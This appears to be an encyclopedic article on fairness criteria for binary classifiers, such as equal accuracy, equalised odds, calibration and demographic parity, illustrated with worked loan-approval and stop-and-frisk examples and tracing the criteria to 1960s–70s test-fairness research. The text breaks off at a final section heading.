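# Equal accuracy, equality of opportunity and fairness constraints in machine classification

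## Groups, predictions and the ways a classifier errs

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into categories using information about each case. A binary classifier has two categories, such as "will repay" and "will default". Lenders, courts and employers use binary classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, who goes free before trial and who gets a job.

Nearly all of these classifiers make mistakes, and the mistakes may fall more heavily on one social group than on another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness try to define that difference precisely enough to measure it. Two of their criteria are equal accuracy and equality of opportunity. Equal accuracy holds when the share of wrong predictions is the same in every group. Equality of opportunity holds when people whose actual outcome is positive are equally likely to be predicted positive in every group. *Classification*, a chapter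 of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, traces similar criteria to the educational testing literature of the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers asked whether admission tests predicted the college grades of Black and white students equally well.

### From an application to a decision

Suppose, for example, that a lender uses a classifier to decide which loan applications to approve. The features x are what the lender knows about an applicant (income, debts, payment history). The true outcome y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default. The classifier's prediction is ŷ, and the lender approves the loan when ŷ = 1.

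The lender builds the classifier from records of past cases. Each record pairs a person's features with a training label, the outcome treated as correct. A learning algorithm then adjusts the classifier until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

Most classifiers work in two steps. The model first computes a score s, which estimates the probability of repayment. The lender then approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. It is 0.5 if a bad loan costs as much as a lost good customer, but bad loans usually cost much more. In an illustration in *Classification*, a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. Lending to someone with score s then pays only if s is greater than 6(1 − s), which puts the threshold at 6/7, or about 0.86. Raising the threshold reduces defaults, but the lender also turns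 away more people who would have repaid.

The same decision can be shown on a plot where each applicant is a point, with income on one axis and debt on the other. A linear classifier draws a straight line, called the decision boundary, with approvals on one side and rejections on the other. If the lender computes income minus twice the debt minus 15, all in thousands of dollars, an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 5 and is approved. An applicant with the same income and a debt of 14 scores −3 and is rejected. Dividing the score by a constant, here √5, gives the signed distance from the boundary, d(x), which is positive on the approval side and negative on the other. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) use this form for the classifiers in *Fairness Constraints*, where the prediction is positive whenever d(x) ≥ 0. With more than two features, the line becomes a plane or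 a higher-dimensional surface, but the rule is the same.

A protected group is one that anti-discrimination law singles out. In American lending, the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It now covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). In formulas, z stands for a person's group.

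### Two groups of 2,000 applicants

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 2,000 loan applicants, and 1,000 people in A and 400 in B would repay. The lender uses the same classifier for everyone, and we know whether each applicant would actually repay. A confusion table sorts the people in a group by true outcome and by prediction.

Group A:

| | Approved (ŷ = 1) | Rejected (ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
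| Would repay (y = 1) | 800 true positives | 200 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Would default (y = 0) | 100 false positives | 900 true negatives | 1,000 |
| Total | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

Group B:

| | Approved (ŷ = 1) | Rejected (ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (y = 1) | 320 true positives | 80 false negatives | 400 |
| Would default (y = 0) | 160 false positives | 1,440 true negatives | 1,600 |
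| Total | 480 | 1,520 | 2,000 |

Here, "positive" means "repays". Many credit models use the opposite convention, with default as the positive outcome, because they are built to predict default. False positives under one convention are false negatives under the other, which *Classification* identifies as a frequent source of confusion.

Every basic rate is a ratio of two numbers in these tables.

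| Rate | What it measures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | Share of the group who would repay | 1,000/2,000 = 50% | 400/2,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of would-be defaulters approved | 100/1,000 = 10% | 160/1,600 = 10% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of would-be repayers rejected | 200/1,000 = 20% | 80/400 = 20% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Share of approvals that go to defaulters | 100/900 = 11.1% | 160/480 = 33.3% |
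| False omission rate (FOR) | Share of rejections that hit repayers | 200/1,100 = 18.2% | 80/1,520 = 5.3% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group approved | 900/2,000 = 45% | 480/2,000 = 24% |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are right | 1,700/2,000 = 85% | 1,760/2,000 = 88% |

The two groups have the same false positive and false negative rates. In either group, an applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of approval, and one who would default has a 10% chance. Yet accuracy is 85% for group A and 88% for group B. The gap is far larger among approved applicants, of whom 88.9% repay in group A and only 66.7% in group B. Rejections are less reliable in group A, where rejected applicants are more than three times as likely as those in group B to be people who would have repaid.

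A classifier can look fair by one error rate and unfair by another because the rates have different denominators. The false positive and false negative rates (FPR and FNR) are the shares of actual negatives and actual positives that the classifier gets wrong. The false discovery and false omission rates (FDR and FOR) are the shares of positive and negative predictions that turn out to be wrong. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) group the rates this way and argue that the choice among them should depend on the consequences of each mistake. For loans, they suggest watching false negatives, since these are deserving applicants who are turned down. For pretrial decisions, they put false positives first, since these can mean jail for someone who was no danger. Where a positive prediction leads to something expensive, such as medical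 treatment, they point to the false discovery rate.

Accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, so it can hide how often each occurs. A lender that rejected every member of group B would be right about 1,600 people out of 2,000. Its accuracy for the group would be 80%, but its false negative rate would be 100%.

### Calibration, parity and two terms from law

The confusion tables record only decisions. Calibration within groups is a property of the scores behind them. It holds when, among people given score s, a share s has the positive outcome in every group:

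P(y = 1 | s, z = A) = P(y = 1 | s, z = B) = s

If 100 people in group A and 50 in group B have a score of 0.8, then 80 and 40 of them should repay. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, distinguish this requirement from a weaker one, in which people with the same score repay equally often in both groups but not necessarily at the rate the score gives. Scores that meet only the weaker requirement can be relabelled to meet the stronger one. Neither requirement determines whether a particular person with a score of 0.8 will repay.

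Real risk scores can be miscalibrated for some groups. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables, which excluded race and gender. The substitute was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but Black borrowers defaulted more often than it predicted, and women slightly less often. Consistent with this, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial and ethnic groups, and loans to women returned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. Black borrowers thus got relatively cheap credit for their actual risk, and women relatively expensive credit. One weakness is that the platform had to infer race and gender, largely from names, because the law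 bars lenders from collecting them for loans of this type.

Demographic parity is simpler. It holds when each group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = B)

The example violates demographic parity because it approves 45% of group A and 24% of group B. The formula for demographic parity doesn't use the true outcome y. As Garg and colleagues point out, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ. In this example, a perfect predictor would approve 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

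Disparate treatment and disparate impact are terms from American discrimination law that computer scientists have turned into formulas. Disparate treatment means that the decision changes with group membership when all other features are the same. It is absent when

P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x)

that is, when learning the applicant's group makes no difference to the prediction once the features are known. Among the examples in CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* is a creditor who requires more paperwork from a minority applicant than from a similarly placed applicant outside the minority. Such conduct is illegal whether or not the creditor consciously means to discriminate. The formula is narrower than the law in one respect. A lender who deliberately uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race also commits disparate treatment, but Zafar and colleagues set such hidden cases aside and deal only with explicit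 use of the protected feature.

Disparate impact means that one group receives favourable decisions more often than another. In the mathematical literature, its absence is the same condition as demographic parity. Analysts often report disparate impact as a ratio of selection rates, which is 24/45 or about 53% here. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

Under the disparate-impact doctrine, as Coots and colleagues describe it, a significant disparity only shifts the burden to the lender, who can still defend the practice by showing that it tracks creditworthiness. In April 2026, however, the CFPB issued a final rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act still allows them for home loans, and some state laws do too, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according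 to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers sued over the rule in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

### Where the true outcomes come from

The all-knowing observer was a simplifying assumption. A real lender has to fill in the rows of the confusion table from records, so every rate that depends on y is only as reliable as those records.

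Someone must first decide what counts as default. In the Federal Reserve credit data that *Classification* analyses, a person counts as a bad performer if they fall 90 days behind on at least one account, or acquire a public record item or a new collection agency account. A different cut-off would move people between the rows. Worse, the training label may be an old decision rather than an outcome. If loan officers once turned down good applicants from group B and the file marks those people as negatives, a classifier that repeats the officers' prejudice will score as accurate. For this reason, Zafar and colleagues recommend error-based criteria, which they group under the name disparate mistreatment, only where reliable ground truth exists. Otherwise, they consider demographic parity more useful, since it needs no labels.

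A lender also sees repayment only for the loans it makes, a problem researchers call selective labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal results among accepted applicants do not guarantee equal results in the whole population. In the running example, the lender is right about 88.9% of approved applicants in group A and 66.7% in group B, although its accuracy across all applicants is higher for group B. The false negative rate among approved applicants is zero in both groups, and would be for any classifier, because none of them were rejected.

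Guessing the missing outcomes also introduces errors. A lender that assumed every rejected applicant would have defaulted would compute an accuracy of 95% for group A and 92% for group B, again ranking the two groups in the wrong order. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion in each group's accuracy depends on the share of the group the lender rejects multiplied by the average error of the guesses.

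Even observed repayments can be misleading. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a lending case in which men borrow under easier conditions, so recorded repayments make them look more creditworthy relative to women than they are. Similarly, suppose that 40 of the 80 good applicants in group B whom the lender wrongly rejected borrowed elsewhere at very high interest rates and defaulted. The records would then show 360 repayers, including 40 false negatives, and the measured false negative rate would fall from 20% to 11.1%. Group B would seem better off than group A, even though the lender's decisions had not changed.

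Experiments by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, suggest that biased labels harm fairness more than underrepresentation does, particularly when other features reveal who belongs to the disadvantaged group. The researchers trained models on seven datasets after either removing members of that group or changing some of their positive labels to negative. They left the test data unaltered to measure the real effect.

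Most auditors have no correctly labeled test data, and without it they can miss a growing gap between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows this with software that outlines regions in photographs of faces. As the level of label corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against correct ones. A developer who tried to reduce the gap measured against the corrupted labels could have made the actual gap wider.

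## The error-rate criteria of Zafar and colleagues and their other names

When a lender or a court has reliable records of true outcomes, an auditor can compare how often a classifier is wrong about each group. Zafar and colleagues named a difference of this kind disparate mistreatment in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, which they presented at the World Wide Web Conference in April 2017. By their definition, a binary classifier avoids disparate mistreatment if its misclassification rate is the same for groups with different values of the sensitive feature z. Since there are several ways to measure misclassification, the definition has five versions:

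- Overall misclassification rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | z = A) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = B)
- False positive rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 0, z = A) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 0, z = B)
- False negative rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 1, z = A) = P(ŷ ≠ y | y = 1, z = B)
- False omission rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = 0, z = A) = P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = 0, z = B)
- False discovery rate: P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = 1, z = A) = P(ŷ ≠ y | ŷ = 1, z = B)

The lender in the running example meets the conditions on false positives and false negatives but fails the other three.

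In practice, Zafar and colleagues let the two sides of each equation differ by up to a chosen tolerance, ε. They train classifiers to meet the conditions on overall misclassification, false positives and false negatives, and leave the other two conditions, which are harder to compute with, to later work.

A classifier trained on real data can meet some error-rate criteria and fail others. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained one on the German Credit Dataset, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. The false negative rate was 14% for both sexes, and the false discovery rate was 27% for men and 26% for women. But the classifier gave a good rating to 70% of the men with bad credit and only 55% of the women with bad credit. Among applicants it rated as bad, 51% of the men and 37% of the women actually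 had good credit. Accuracy was 68% for men and 71% for women, a gap that Verma and Rubin considered small enough to ignore. They counted a six-point gap in the share of good ratings as a failure but never stated a tolerance, so a stricter auditor could conclude from the same numbers that accuracy was unequal.

### Six pedestrians and three classifiers

Zafar and colleagues illustrate their definition with an invented police stop-and-frisk program. Three classifiers, C1, C2 and C3, each decide whether to stop a pedestrian on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Each can use the pedestrian's gender, whether their clothing has a suspicious bulge, and whether they are near a crime scene.

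| Person | Bulge | Near crime scene | Has weapon | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Man 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Stop | Stop | Let go |
| Man 3 | No | Yes | No | Stop | Let go | Stop |
| Woman 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop | Let go | Stop |
| Woman 2 | Yes | No | No | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Woman 3 | No | No | Yes | Let go | Stop | Let go |

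A positive prediction here means a stop, so it is bad for the person who receives it. Counting the decisions gives these rates, with men first and women second:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share stopped | 100%, 67% | 67%, 67% | 67%, 67% |
| Overall misclassification rate | 33%, 67% | 0%, 67% | 67%, 67% |
| False positive rate | 100%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| False negative rate | 0%, 50% | 0%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
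| False discovery rate | 33%, 50% | 0%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| False omission rate | None let go, 100% | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

C1 makes the same decision for any man and woman with the same features, so it has no disparate treatment. It has disparate impact because it stops every man but only two of the three women. It also has disparate mistreatment because it catches both armed men but misses one of the two armed women.

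C2 stops men and women equally often, so it has no disparate impact. It does have disparate treatment, because it stops Man 1 but not Woman 1, although their features are identical. It also has disparate mistreatment, because it classifies all three men correctly but two of the three women incorrectly.

C3 also has disparate treatment, because it stops Woman 2 and lets Man 2 go. It has neither disparate impact nor disparate mistreatment, and all five error rates are the same for men and women.

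Yet C3 is wrong about four of the six people, more than either of the other two classifiers. The conditions compare error rates between groups but do not limit how high those rates can be. A rule that stopped everyone would have no disparate treatment, impact or mistreatment, and would make only two mistakes.

Zafar and colleagues took the setting from New York's stop-and-frisk program. They write that weapon discovery rates that differ by race would be disparate mistreatment, and they cite an analysis by Goel and colleagues that found more mistaken stops of Black pedestrians than of white ones. They describe this as a difference in false positive rates. But a discovery rate is calculated only from the people police stopped, so by the paper's own definitions the share of stops that find no weapon is a false discovery rate.

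### Why compare errors instead of outcomes

Zafar and colleagues had already worked on disparate impact. They argue that it can mislead when the true outcomes are known, because a real difference in outcomes may justify the difference in decisions.

Suppose the lender in the running example had to approve 45% of both groups. It would need to approve 900 people in group B, where only 400 would repay, so at least 500 loans would go to people who default. It could instead cut approvals in group A to 24%, but would then turn away at least 520 of the 1,000 good applicants there. Zafar and colleagues call this a risk of reverse discrimination against qualified candidates. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because white firefighters outscored minority candidates.

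A lender can also satisfy demographic parity while treating one group carelessly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. This could happen without bad intent if the lender had little training data on one of the groups, but comparing the groups' error rates would expose the problem.

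All of this assumes that the labels are right. Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false negative rates for loan decisions, but they also list loan approval among the areas where the records may reflect biased human judgments. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the label records. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, consider it realistic to treat actual repayment as an objective label. They are more doubtful about past hiring decisions, and repeat an earlier warning to use error-based measures with caution in such cases.

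Auditors without trustworthy labels often use demographic parity instead. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry, describe a test that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation. The test compares each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. They prove that this is demographic parity in another form. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that demographic parity misleads when base rates differ and is particularly easy to game.

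### Choosing among the error rates

Even with good labels, someone has to decide which error rate to equalise. Zafar and colleagues prefer to equalise false positive rates in bail decisions, false negative rates in lending and false discovery rates in costly treatment, because of the harm each mistake does. On bail, they quote the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. They give no example for the false omission rate. By the same reasoning, it would matter when a negative prediction ends the search for a problem, as when a clinic sends a patient home.

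Equal accuracy makes most sense when both kinds of mistake are about equally bad. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) say in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that analysts seldom use it because it does not separate accuracy on successes from accuracy on failures. They recommend weighting the errors by how bad they are if missing a dangerous person is twice as bad as detaining a harmless one.

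Berk and colleagues also define treatment equality, which Zafar and colleagues do not include. It holds when the ratio of false negatives to false positives is the same in each group. In the running example, the lender wrongly rejects two people in group A for every one it wrongly approves. In group B, it wrongly rejects one person for every two it wrongly approves, even though the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

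### The same criteria under other names

Several research teams defined these conditions at about the same time. Zafar and colleagues describe the work of Hardt and colleagues as concurrent with their own. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as the requirement that predictions be independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome. For a binary classifier, this means equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. They argue that this requirement gives decision makers a reason to collect better data on every group, because a model that works well only for the majority will not meet it. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalised odds by adjusting a classifier after it is trained, while Zafar and colleagues build their conditions into training.

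Equality of opportunity, their weaker requirement, applies only to people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as those who would repay a loan. It does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

Other names for these criteria come from research on criminal justice. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, call equal false positive rates "predictive equality". In their setting, this means that defendants who would not commit a violent crime if released are detained at the same rate in every racial group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studies COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. She calls it "predictive parity" when people rated high-risk reoffend at the same rate in each group, which is the same as equal false discovery rates.

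In the later paper *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) call equal accuracy "accuracy parity". Defrance and De Bie (2023) call equal false positive rates "false positive parity".

| What is equal across groups | Names |
|---|---|
| Overall misclassification rate | Equal accuracy; overall accuracy equality (Berk and colleagues); accuracy parity (Zhao and colleagues) |
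| False positive rate | Predictive equality (Corbett-Davies and colleagues); false positive parity (Defrance and De Bie) |
| False negative rate | Equality of opportunity (Hardt and colleagues); false negative error rate balance (Verma and Rubin) |
| False positive and false negative rates | Equalised odds (Hardt and colleagues); error rate balance (Chouldechova); conditional procedure accuracy equality (Berk and colleagues) |
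| False discovery rate | Predictive parity (Chouldechova) |
| False omission rate | Predictive equality (Defrance and De Bie) |
| False discovery and false omission rates | Conditional use accuracy equality (Berk and colleagues) |

"Predictive equality" appears twice in the table because it has two meanings. The lender in the running example satisfies it in the sense of Corbett-Davies and colleagues but violates it in the sense of Defrance and De Bie.

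"Disparate mistreatment" is just as ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues use it for a violation of equal accuracy alone, while Verma and Rubin and, more recently, Bargh and colleagues use it as another name for equalised odds. The running example satisfies equalised odds but not equal accuracy, so whether it has disparate mistreatment depends on the definition. *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) stays closer to the original definition and treats equal accuracy as one version among several. *Coping with Mistreatment in Fair Algorithms* (2021) redefines the term to concern bias against majority groups in classifiers trained for equality of opportunity.

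Zafar and colleagues contributed to the confusion in their 2019 paper by first defining disparate mistreatment as a difference in accuracy and then saying that other authors call it equality of opportunity or predictive equality. Those two names refer to different error rates, and equalizing either rate does not guarantee equal accuracy.

The names also depend on which outcome is called positive. Research on reoffending usually treats the bad outcome, a new crime, as positive. Berk and colleagues note that equality of opportunity then concerns the people who did not reoffend. It therefore requires equal false positive rates, which makes it the same condition as Corbett-Davies and colleagues' predictive equality.

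### Forerunners in test fairness

Most of these criteria existed long before machine learning researchers took an interest in them. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to research from 1966 to 1976 on educational and employment tests. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had banned discrimination by employers and by federally funded universities, and researchers wanted to know whether standard tests violated it.

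In 1966, T. Anne Cleary proposed a definition of test bias based on a single line that predicts college grades from test scores for all students. She called a test biased against a group if the line consistently predicted grades that were too low for its members. She compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias, though later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Her criterion is a precursor of the weaker form of calibration, in which a given score means the same in every group. The two match exactly only under certain statistical assumptions, such as normally distributed scores and grades.

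Robert Thorndike and others objected that Cleary's approach overlooked differences in false positive and false negative rates when base rates differ. In 1971 Thorndike proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same for each group. In the running example, this ratio is 900/1,000 or 0.9 for group A and 480/400 or 1.2 for group B. The lender therefore favours group B by Thorndike's standard, although good applicants have an 80% chance of approval in both groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell know of no modern equivalent of Thorndike's criterion.

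Richard Darlington put the competing ideas into a common form in the same year, using correlations among group membership, test score and true outcome. Suppose group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, and the test score has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. Darlington's four criteria then allow these correlations between group membership and test score:

| Criterion | Allowed correlation | Modern counterpart |
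|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 | Weaker form of calibration |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 | None |
| Darlington's third | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | Equalised odds |
| Darlington's fourth | 0 | Demographic parity |

The modern counterparts match exactly only when the variables are normally distributed. As a test becomes less accurate, Cleary's criterion allows a larger correlation between group and score, while the counterpart of equalised odds allows a smaller one. Thorndike's criterion always falls between them, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

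Nancy Cole's 1973 criterion is the same as equality of opportunity. Robert Linn described predictive parity that year, without advocating it. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described both equalised odds and the combination that Berk and colleagues call conditional use accuracy equality. They rejected equalised odds partly because they thought it required equal base rates, which Hutchinson and Mitchell identify as a mistake. The running example satisfies equalised odds even though its base rates differ.

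Hutchinson and Mitchell's list of early criteria does not include equal overall accuracy. Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness largely stopped after 1976. In 2001, Cole wrote that the field had never found an analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

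## How equal accuracy relates to equalised odds and calibration

The lender in the running example rejects 20% of good applicants and approves 10% of bad ones in both groups, yet it is right about 85% of group A and 88% of group B. The difference comes from the base rates. False negatives happen only among people who would repay, who make up a share p of the group. False positives happen only among the rest. The error rate, which is one minus accuracy, is therefore

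error = p × FNR + (1 − p) × FPR

The error rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 for group A and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 for group B. Group B has four bad applicants for every good one, so its error rate is closer to the false positive rate, which is lower than the false negative rate.

### The accuracy gap under equalised odds

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same FPR and the same FNR. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's then leaves a simple product, which Zhao and colleagues derive:

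accuracy gap = |p_A − p_B| × |FPR − FNR|

In the running example, the accuracy gap is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Under equalised odds, the gap is zero only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier's false positive rate equals its false negative rate.

Suppose the lender changes its classifier so that both rates are 15% in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
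| Good applicants approved | 850 of 1,000 | 340 of 400 |
| Bad applicants approved | 150 of 1,000 | 240 of 1,600 |
| Accuracy | 1,700/2,000 = 85% | 1,700/2,000 = 85% |
| Approvals that are right | 850/1,000 = 85% | 340/580 = 58.6% |
| Rejections that are right | 850/1,000 = 85% | 1,360/1,420 = 95.8% |

The lender now satisfies both equalised odds and equal accuracy. Its approvals are still much less reliable in group B, because the same 15% false positive rate applies to many more bad applicants there.

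The lender now approves 70 more people who repay and 130 more who default than it did with the original classifier, so its total mistakes rise from 540 to 600. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, as in the earlier illustration, the change costs the lender as much as the profit on 710 good loans. A lender that cares more about one kind of mistake will usually want the two error rates to differ, and that difference creates the accuracy gap.

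### Zhao and colleagues' bound

Real classifiers rarely satisfy equalised odds perfectly. Zhao and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, prove a bound that holds for any binary classifier:

accuracy gap ≤ |p_A − p_B| × (FPR + FNR) + 2Δ

Here FPR and FNR are the rates for all groups combined. Δ is the difference between the groups in FPR or in FNR, whichever is larger, and measures how far the classifier is from equalised odds.

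The proof starts by subtracting one group's error rate from the other's, which gives one difference for false positives and one for false negatives. Zhao and colleagues then replace the groups' rates with the pooled rate in each difference. For false positives, this leaves |p_A − p_B| × FPR plus a correction. The pooled rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, so it lies between them, and its distances from the two rates add up to the difference between them. The correction is therefore at most Δ. The same argument covers false negatives, and adding the two parts gives the bound.

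The bound can be far above the true gap. For the original lender, the bound is 9 points and the actual gap is 3. The bound is also 9 points for the classifier with both rates at 15%, which has no gap. The bound depends on the sum of FPR and FNR, which is 30% in both cases, while the actual gap depends on the difference between them.

Zhao and colleagues train their classifier to minimise the sum of the two error rates, and write that this is enough to achieve equal accuracy among classifiers with equalised odds. A small sum does guarantee a small accuracy gap, but it guarantees a gap of zero only if the classifier makes no mistakes. A classifier with the lowest achievable sum may still have unequal error rates.

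A lender can also close the accuracy gap by giving up equalised odds. Starting from the original classifier, it could approve 60 more defaulters in group B, which would raise that group's false positive rate from 10% to 13.75%. The lender would then make 300 mistakes in each group and be 85% accurate for both. This would make its decisions about group B less accurate without helping anyone in group A.

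### Do the base rates have to be equal?

Zhao and colleagues concluded that a classifier can guarantee equalised odds and equal accuracy together, which they had described as an open question. Defrance and De Bie reached the same conclusion by checking all 35 sets of three criteria from a list of seven. They counted a set as possible only if it could hold for a real range of base rates and classifiers. Five sets passed, including the one that combines equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal accuracy.

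Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) seem to contradict this in a later paper, *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*. They study software that detects which demographic groups a social media post is about. They consider missing a group as bad as flagging the wrong one, so they prefer equal accuracy to equalised odds. In support, they offer a theorem that the two criteria can hold together only if base rates are equal or the model "engages in random prediction".

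The theorem's algebra is right, but "random" is the wrong label for its exception. In the proof, the exception occurs when the true positive rate and the false positive rate add up to 1. Since the true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate, this means that the false positive and false negative rates are equal, which is the condition that Zhao and colleagues found. The lender with both error rates at 15% meets this condition, since it approves 85% of good applicants and 15% of bad ones, but it is clearly not guessing.

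A lender that guessed would approve good and bad applicants equally often, so that 1 − FNR = FPR. That condition belongs to a different pair of criteria. Garg and colleagues show that under equalised odds the gap in selection rates is

selection gap = |p_A − p_B| × |1 − FNR − FPR|

which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 points in the running example, the difference between 45% and 24%. Bargh and colleagues prove the same condition in another form. When base rates differ, a classifier can therefore satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity only by predicting no better than chance. Equal accuracy doesn't demand this. The two conditions coincide only when FPR and FNR are both 50%.

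Gupta and colleagues have a second theorem with no exception for any kind of classifier. It concerns a measure that is zero only when the groups have the same FPR and the same FNR, which is equalised odds again. The proof drops the error rates from the last equation, and what remains is true whatever the base rates are. Keeping the error rates in gives

(FPR − FNR) × (p_A − p_B) = 0

so the exception applies here too.

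Their own illustration comes very close to satisfying both criteria. It has 200 posts, of which 100 target group A and 20 target group B. A first classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% for both groups, and its accuracy is 75% for A and 71% for B. This gap matches the identity, which gives 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 points. A second classifier has 77% accuracy and a 23% false positive rate for both groups. Its true positive rates are 77% for A and 75% for B, a difference of less than half a post in group B.

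Gupta and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that equalised odds does not guarantee equal accuracy. Most classifiers have different false positive and false negative rates, so even when they satisfy equalised odds, their accuracy differs between groups with different base rates.

### Equally reliable predictions

An auditor can also sort the lender's mistakes by prediction, using the false discovery and false omission rates (FDR and FOR). If r is the selection rate, then

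error = r × FDR + (1 − r) × FOR

For group A this is 0.45 × 0.111 + 0.55 × 0.182 = 0.15, the same error rate as before.

Now suppose that predictions are equally reliable in both groups, so that FDR and FOR are the same. The accuracy gap becomes

accuracy gap = |r_A − r_B| × |FDR − FOR|

The selection rates cannot be equal here unless the base rates are. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use the fact that everyone who would repay is either approved or rejected, which means that

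p = r × (1 − FDR) + (1 − r) × FOR

Two groups with the same selection rate r, FDR and FOR also have the same base rate p. So if groups have equal FDR and FOR but different base rates, their selection rates must differ, and their accuracy is equal only if FDR = FOR.

A score with only two values, 0.9 and 0.1, meets this requirement. Suppose the lender gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 people in group A and 250 in group B, and 0.1 to everyone else. The score is calibrated in both groups, and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.9.

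| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9, approved | 1,000 people, 900 repay | 250 people, 225 repay |
| Score 0.1, rejected | 1,000 people, 100 would repay | 1,750 people, 175 would repay |
| Accuracy | 1,800/2,000 = 90% | 1,800/2,000 = 90% |
| False positive rate | 100/1,000 = 10% | 25/1,600 = 1.6% |
| False negative rate | 100/1,000 = 10% | 175/400 = 43.75% |

Every approval and every rejection has a 90% chance of being right in both groups. Yet the lender rejects almost half of the good applicants in group B and only a tenth of those in group A. A classifier can therefore satisfy both equal accuracy and calibration while largely violating equality of opportunity.

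Defrance and De Bie found numerically that equal FDR, equal FOR and equal accuracy can be satisfied together for a range of base rates, but not for all. The formula for p may explain why. If FDR and FOR both equal some error rate e, then p is a weighted average of 1 − e and e, so it must lie between them. A lender that is wrong 10% of the time can satisfy all three conditions for groups with base rates between 10% and 90%. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the range narrows to between 30% and 70%, which excludes group B's base rate of 20%.

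### Equal accuracy on its own

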